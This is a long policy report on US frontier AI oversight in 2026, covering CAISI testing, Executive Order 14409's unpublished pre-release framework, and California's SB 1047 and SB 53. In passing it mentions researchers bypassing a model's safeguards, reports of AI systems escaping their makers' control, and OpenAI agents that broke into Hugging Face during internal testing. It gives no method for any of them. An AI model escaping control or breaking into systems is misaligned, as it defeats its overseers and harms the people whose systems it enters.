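On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of leading models. The Journal relied on several people familiar with the matter, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Gizmodo's summary of the story named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Republican Senator Budd responded to the report with a letter to Cairncross on 26 June, asking him to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). In November ABC News also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun in August to ask why.

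The center still published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, more than a month after the reported instruction. NIST's list also includes later guidance on handling incidents during testing and a draft on measuring "uplift," or how much AI helps a person do something. In October the company Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the instruction or relaxed it by July. Either way, American developers have had little reason to fear a critical public report, both before June and since.

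The reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained in August that the latest ones reportedly left out content manipulation. The key findings of the GLM-5.2 report do not mention Communist Party talking points, which CAISI had measured for Kimi K2 Thinking eight months earlier.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently gained more direct control of the center, whose officials would now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others hope the arrangement will bring the center more influence and money. The center has little legal protection because Congress has not written its responsibilities into law. Outsiders also have trouble finding out what the administration asks of developers. In November the administration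 declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about its voluntary testing framework, though it had settled a lawsuit over them in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Whether findings have changed a release

Federal testers have found flaws in AI systems. In 2025 OpenAI said that working with NIST had given it insights into two new vulnerabilities in its systems. CyberScoop reported that a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer an AI agent was working on and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers had thought the flaws were useless to an attacker until researchers combined them with a known way of hijacking agents. This was valuable security work, but there is no sign that it delayed a release.

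In June 2026 the government forced two Anthropic models off the market, though not because of a CAISI finding. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. It had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and private groups, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the export-control letter barring foreigners from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for all users.

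The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could find the same flaws. The company trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Its assessment may have helped end the ban on 30 June. However, Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to the decisions, which it attributes to a struggle for influence among the President's advisers and several business leaders.

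Federal testing came closest to delaying a release with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company then announced a general release for 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

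Press reports and the White House disagreed about whether the government had given permission. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, wrote that the Commerce Department had signed off on the release. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026). The official was right about the testing agreements, which don't give anyone a veto. But OpenAI acted roughly as if it needed permission, letting the government approve its first customers one by one and holding back the wider release while officials ran more tests.

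No published CAISI finding explains the GPT-5.6 delay. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, and officials knew about those before the extra testing. The tests may have revealed something that OpenAI then fixed, or they may only have reassured people.

### Could a large developer refuse?

One defense of these agreements is that they work like rules in practice, because no large developer wants to be seen publicly refusing a safety test. Some evidence supports this. Five leading developers have signed, and OpenAI went along with the limited release even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees it was "not our preferred long term model." After the June ban, Anthropic promised the government more than it had before, including expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside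 the evaluators, and computing power for the evaluators' research.

But both companies made these concessions just after the Commerce Department used export law to take two models off the market. OpenAI may have cared about its reputation, or it may have feared a similar letter. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of a letter cannot be the whole explanation. If fear did play a part, that pressure came from export law, not from the testing agreements.

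Reputation also puts pressure on developers only when outsiders can see what they did. If a developer gave the testers a model too late to examine properly, or ignored a warning, the public would probably never learn of it. The lack of an agreement is easier to notice, but Meta, which had joined the 2023 commitments, was not among the five companies with agreements in May 2026.

A developer can also sign an agreement without acting on the results. Transformer points out that nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. More staff and money might therefore give CAISI more influence over developers, even without new legal powers.

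Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, but the administration has continued to rely on voluntary promises. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new safety pact. ABC News reported that, as of early November, his administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were complying.

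## The 2026 order on pre-release access to frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal officials a second way to access frontier models before release, alongside CAISI's testing agreements. Developers can decline to take part. The administration has never published the framework for carrying out the order, so most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks and a lawsuit.

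### Why the administration returned to frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld a general release because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. It gave access to selected organizations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

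Trump's order does not mention Mythos, but lawyers quickly connected the two. A legal commentary on Mondaq named the model as a catalyst for the policy change, and *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease et al., 2026) traced the order to reports that frontier models could find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale. The order's contents fit that account, since nearly all of it concerns cyber defense, including help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

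This focus also let the administration address frontier models again without conceding that Biden was right to regulate them. The order's opening section still praises Trump for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers. On the day he signed it, the White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models," according to PBS.

### The draft that Trump shelved in May

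Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May, and executives had been invited to the Oval Office for the ceremony, but he pulled out hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the reversal to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted." Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

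The draft would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days, and the signed order cut this to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Developers could have refused access under either version, so the dispute was about how much the government could ask for. BGR found only one other notable change, the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI," referring to the agency that approves new drugs, but the draft and the final order both ruled out licensing. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war," because Trump then signed practically the same document.

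### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to complete two tasks in consultation with several other offices.

The order first required a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." Unlike the compute threshold in Biden's order, a capability threshold can cover a small model that is very good at hacking, but a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the criteria are also not subject to the public comment process that normally accompanies federal standards.

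The order clearly has the NSA director set the threshold, but it is less clear about who applies it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both jobs, which would leave nobody outside the government to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision.

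The second task was to design a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to":

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

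Under the order's text, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. Many reports, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead describe the period as a review before public release. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, its chosen partners could have it by 31 March, and the public could get it weeks or months later. The order sets no length for the partners' stage. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer two days, and the text does not require it to wait for the government's findings.

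Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for requiring a license. The clause does not stop them from using another law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later, when it sent Anthropic the export-control letter.

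### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, Forlini reported. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Google as a participant. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already seen a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked to keep running A/B tests (comparisons of model versions) during development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

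People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios. It defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. Models under review must stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several offices share the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which may explain why so many reports treat the 30 days as a wait before the public launch.

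The administration did not plan to publish any of this, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected on X that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño accepted that some test details must stay secret because attackers could use them. But he saw no such reason to hide the definition of a covered model, and argued that the public has no grounds for trusting the results of a review nobody can examine. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that by September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking for publication.

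The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) lists state lawmakers among those who need to know the federal rules, and California state senator Josh Becker filed a declaration in support. A first batch of 132 pages arrived in mid-September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything was redacted. The readable parts showed little more than that the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

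On 30 October the government refused to release any part of a second set of 30 records. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes the government's index of these records, which is still the best official evidence of how the system works. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials chose these partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office.

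The dates show that officials were clearing customers more than a month before the framework was finished. The first message was sent the day before OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6, so it may concern that release, although the published summary does not identify the models. The government also based its refusal partly on a national security exemption for classified information. But in August a White House official had defended the secrecy while treating the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified some of it later, but they have not explained the difference. The October refusal was the latest known step as of early December 2026.

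### Did any of it become compulsory?

The order created no legal duties for developers. The cybersecurity clearinghouse created under section 2, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE, is also voluntary. The "Binding Operational Directives" that the order calls for bind federal agencies, not developers.

The order's idea of trusted partners briefly acquired legal force, entirely through export law. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June led Anthropic to suspend all access to its Mythos and Fable models within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy. The department then allowed Mythos 5 back for a limited group of "trusted partners," and for a few days that status determined who could lawfully use the model, until the department lifted the controls altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks,"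 a standard export-control concern, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Many lawyers and analysts nevertheless think that large developers have no real choice. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system." The commentary on Mondaq reached a similar view more cautiously, citing the risk of national security scrutiny and the harm to a company's reputation. Ropes & Gray adds that pressure to join could build over time. If most developers join, participation may become the accepted standard of care, and a company that stayed out could find its decision hard to explain after an accident.

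The government has also shown it is willing to apply pressure. In June the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*), and by August Meta was in talks. Federal contracts also give officials leverage. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes companies pitching safety ideas partly to keep those contracts. They had recently seen the Defense Department penalize Anthropic, which had fallen out with the administration. In Anthropic's suit over the penalties, the U.S. District Court (2026) found that the government had wanted to "make a public example" of the company for criticizing it.

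A developer can refuse pre-release access without breaking any law. According to Campus Technology, the administration has not publicly confirmed any procurement or funding condition tied to the framework. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans."

The examples of pressure are also less direct than they look. The court's findings concern punishment for criticism, in a dispute that began before the order existed. Anthropic had already tested Fable with the government when the export-control letter arrived, so the letter can hardly have been a penalty for refusing a review. If anything, it showed that cooperation did not protect a company. No developer is known to have refused to take part in the framework, so nobody has seen how the administration would respond to a refusal. The evidence supports the claim that large developers have good reason to fear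 the government's other powers and that joining the framework may be a way to stay on good terms with the government, which is a narrower claim than de facto licensing.

The five questions from the start of this report bring out how far the order falls short of the duty that Trump revoked:

| | Reporting duty under Biden's order | Trump's 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Companies that received the Commerce survey | Federal officials only |
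| What is its legal authority? | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | The President's general authority; the order cites no specific statute |
| What sanction follows a breach? | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | None in the order |
| Who enforces it? | Commerce and the Attorney General | Nobody |
| How easily can someone undo it? | A later President can revoke the order | A President can revoke the order, and a developer can decline to take part |

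The framework might contain terms that bind a company once it joins, such as a confidentiality agreement, but outsiders cannot check. The order did not displace any state duty and, unlike Trump's order of December 2025, does not address state AI laws.

### The risks it leaves out

The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A model could be dangerous in one of those ways and still fall below the NSA's threshold if it were mediocre at hacking. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the most capable general models tend to be good at many things. CAISI can also test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, and the leaked definition refers to national security risks in general, which officials could interpret broadly.

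The exclusion of open models is harder to excuse. According to Axios, the framework expressly avoids restricting them after release. Yet a check before release matters most for these models, because a developer cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

The framework's timing creates another gap. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing, and the company had not yet offered the models to anyone outside. A review that begins at most 30 days before release to trusted partners would come too late to prevent such an incident, and encouraging companies to submit nearly finished models delays it further.

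## California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The bill went further than Biden's order, which required only reports. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and would have let the state sue developers that broke these rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no court ruled on whether a state could impose such duties.

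### Which models and harms it covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. At a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations would cost $100 million, so the two main thresholds would coincide. If the price halved, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

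In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the bill was aimed at models that did not yet exist. The committee admitted that nobody knew whether 10^26 was the right line, since models of that size might be harmless or models a tenth as large might be dangerous.

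The bill defined a "critical harm" as one of the following, or something comparably grave:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it.

It put no number on "mass casualties." It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

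### What one developer would have had to do

Suppose a company had planned to start training a model in March 2026, using 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million.

Before training began, the company would have needed security good enough to deter sophisticated attackers, and the ability to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, how they accounted for later modifications to the model, and the conditions for a shutdown. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The company would also have had to name senior staff to enforce the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

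Before release, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If the tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, for example, the company would have had to add safeguards and then judge the remaining risk. If that risk was unreasonable, the company could not have released the model or used it internally for work such as writing software. The bill would have allowed only training, evaluation and legal compliance. The company would have judged the risk itself, without an official's advance approval, though a court might later have disagreed. Within 30 days of release, its chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General.

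Suppose the company discovered that someone had stolen the model's weights. If the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, the company would have had 72 hours to report it to the Attorney General. The theft alone would not have put the company in breach. But if its security had been inadequate and the thief used the weights to attack a water system, the state could have sought damages, a court order and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing, which is $20 million in this example. The limit for a later violation would have been 30 percent, or $60 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

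A court judging whether the company had taken reasonable care would have considered how good its protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A company that honestly published a weak protocol and fully followed it could still have lost. This is the main difference between a duty of care and a duty to disclose.

Other provisions would have helped the state detect violations. Starting in 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The bill would have barred them from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, including concerns about a dangerous model below the thresholds. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able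 to shut those customers' models down.

### The amendments of August 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill, softened it considerably in mid-August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed the changes for one of the bill's sponsoring groups. The main ones were:

| | June 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | Reasonable assurance of safety | Reasonable care |
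| State regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent risk |
| Basis for penalties | Cost of developing the model, excluding labor | Cost of the computing |
| Fine-tuning threshold | Operations only | Operations and more than $10 million |

The new standard addressed a problem that the Assembly committee had noticed in June. The original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the original computation. But a few hundred thousand tokens (fragments of text) can begin to change a model's behavior, and leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much retraining, and the final bill required developers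 to take only reasonable precautions.

Some amendments made the bill stricter. They required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of just sending them to the state, and required auditors to follow binding rules.

The changes partly won over Anthropic (2024), which told Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. It still worried that the state could go to court before any harm had occurred, and that the audit rules were complicated enough to be misused.

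The Senate had passed the bill 32–1 in May. The Assembly approved the final version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the bill had become milder. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

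### Should Washington regulate instead?

OpenAI opposed the bill mainly because a state had written it. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter, and that the relevant expertise is in federal bodies such as the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. It warned that states competing for the few specialists would spread them too thinly, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. The company thought states should stick to issues like biased hiring software, deepfakes and data centers. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision," as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was roughly fair, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but said little against the protocols themselves.

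Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom for a veto on 15 August. Such opposition from a state's own delegation was unusual, and it went beyond whether states or Washington should regulate AI. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had already written to Wiener on 7 August. In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she argued that the science of AI safety was immature, that companies would leave California, and that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what others did with them. The eight members added that developers could not "completely control what end users do," according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The final bill required reasonable care rather than complete control, but because a developer cannot recall published weights,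 reasonable care would probably have meant withholding some of them.

In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo argued that states should defer to Congress on the bill's subject, although both had fought to protect California's privacy and clean-air laws from federal preemption (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They argued that if California restricted an open model, a developer could release it in another state and Californians could still download it. They also argued that only the federal government could negotiate international rules.

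Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, also opposed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed," Fortune (2024) reported. Politico had suggested that she was protecting her daughter, who might run against Wiener for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had nothing to do with elections.

Supporters mostly answered that Congress would not act. Wiener told Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks." California had already stepped in on data privacy, social media and net neutrality. He also said the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. This was a good answer to the threat that companies would move, but a weaker one to the problem of open models, which can reach Californians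 through people who do no business there. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi more bluntly accused members of a gridlocked Congress of obstructing a state that was making progress.

Anthropic agreed with OpenAI about who should ideally regulate. It told Newsom that catastrophic risks might be best handled federally "in theory," but that it doubted Congress would act in time. As of December 2026, Congress has not acted.

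In its letter, OpenAI also offered little in place of the bill. It cited Biden's executive order, which lasted less than five more months, and three bills in Congress. It said these bills would support the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and train workers, but it mentioned no duties they would place on companies like itself. Its argument about expertise was stronger, but SB 1047 partly addressed it by requiring California's guidance to be consistent with the federal institute's.

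Wiener said he proposed the bill because Congress had not acted. But he had published an outline of it in September 2023, several weeks before Biden signed his executive order on AI, so he did not wait to see whether that order would work.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom did not accept that the matter belonged to Washington. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and said safety protocols "must be adopted."

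Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

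Newsom was right that the bill would have missed some dangerous models. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, but SB 1047 had no equivalent. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, training such a model would cost about $100,000, far below the bill's $100 million minimum. State officials could not have fixed this, because the bill let them change the number of operations every year but not the minimum cost.

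But the danger of some small models is a reason to cover them too, not to exempt large ones. Newsom's point about high-risk settings is also less persuasive for the harms this bill covers, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if its owner sells it for a low-risk use, such as suggesting recipes.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called that bill "much narrower than its predecessor." The report from the expert group he convened after the veto may have changed Newsom's mind. More likely, he could accept an imperfect threshold for a duty to disclose, but not for a duty of care with penalties in the tens of millions of dollars.

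### What each side took from the defeat

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener said the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers." The federal reporting duty was still in force, but it restricted very little. Wiener also complained that Newsom's office had not raised its criticisms while he could still change the bill, and said he would work with the governor's expert group the next year. The sponsors disagreed about how bad the defeat was. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the technology industry's wealth and influence, while Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the bill had started a national movement.

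Before the veto, Anthropic said it thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents were slow to take unnecessary burdens on companies seriously. It advised making future rules as "clean" as possible.

Opponents of the bill also expected work on AI safety to continue after the veto. The California Chamber of Commerce called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" and expected more work on standards in 2025 (CalChamber, 2024). Lofgren repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level and said that Congress and the administration were "both moving" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Advocates soon wrote to California's members of Congress, asking them to act on that argument by passing the parts of the bill they had said they liked (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following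 SB 1047 Veto*).

In their August letter, Lofgren and Eshoo had praised three of those parts: whistleblower protection, public reporting and a public computing cluster for researchers. Congress did not enact them for frontier developers, but Wiener put versions of all three into SB 53.

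## California's SB 53 and what it requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and on 1 January 2026 it became the first American statute in force on catastrophic risk from frontier models. It requires the largest developers to publish their own precautions and then follow them, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. All frontier developers must also report certain incidents to the state. The act does not let officials delay or stop a release.

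### The working group's report

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and called its approach "trust but verify." It argued that developers know the most about what their models can do, so the state should make them disclose it and outsiders should check the disclosures. As a warning, it cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. But the group doubted that disclosure would be enough for AI, because developers themselves do not fully understand their models' risks.

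At the time, SB 53 was a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate had already passed it 37–0. In July, Wiener added transparency rules that drew on the group's advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

The final act follows much of that advice. It protects whistleblowers, requires developers to report incidents, and lets the public report them voluntarily. The group had also advised policymakers to focus on risks beyond those posed by earlier technology, such as search engines. Accordingly, the act does not cover risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

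Legislators departed from the group's advice on two points. The group considered independent assessment essential, but the act does not require it. The group also cautioned against using a company's size to decide whom to cover, because a small company, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build a risky model. But SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups criticized this in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in September.

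### Who owes which duty

Suppose a startup with $400 million in annual revenue begins training a model and plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations. It becomes a frontier developer as soon as training starts. It is not a large one unless it shares an owner with other companies and their combined revenue exceeds $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides the main duties as follows:

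| Duty | Who owes it | Who sees the result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review at least once a year |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | At or before release |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
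| Incident reports | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days |
| No misleading statements | All frontier developers, with an extra rule for large ones | – | At all times |

The startup would therefore have to publish a short transparency report, report incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk. As a smaller developer, it would not face the act's fine for breaking any of these duties.

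### Frameworks and transparency reports

A safety framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. The most important are the thresholds for deciding whether a model could be dangerous, the safeguards the developer then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The others include the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight.

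The act leaves developers to decide what to do about each of these subjects. On third parties, the text requires only an account of how the developer approaches using them, although Brookings says the frameworks must "include independent assessments." A company that used no outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so. The Assembly committee likewise understood the bill as making developers explain "whether and how" they manage risks.

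A developer can also change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model under the weaker rule, and tell the public a few weeks later.

The transparency report covers one model at a time. Every frontier developer must list seven basic facts:

- its website
- a way to contact it
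- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. The useful part is the summary that large developers must add, which covers their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They may put all this in a system card, a technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

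In both documents, developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Unlike SB 1047, the act does not let the Attorney General demand those versions, so state lawyers would have to get them through an investigation.

### Models that stay inside the company

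A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, or that it shares mainly for evaluation. Companies often use their most capable models internally for months, so the act requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

As in Biden's order, the word "any" means that a developer that has done no assessment has nothing to send. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that such rules give companies a reason to skip assessments or do them badly. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess internal risks, and then to do what they described.

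The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The act lets officials share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but it does not mention sharing the summaries. Legislators may therefore never see the documents most likely to describe a dangerous model before its release.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

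A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. It must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The trade groups objected that a company may not have all the facts within 15 days, but the company can amend its report later.

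The harder question is which incidents qualify. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed a broader definition than the one that became law:

| Event | July 2025 proposal | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Always reportable | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Reportable if harm results | The same |
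| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or loss of property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
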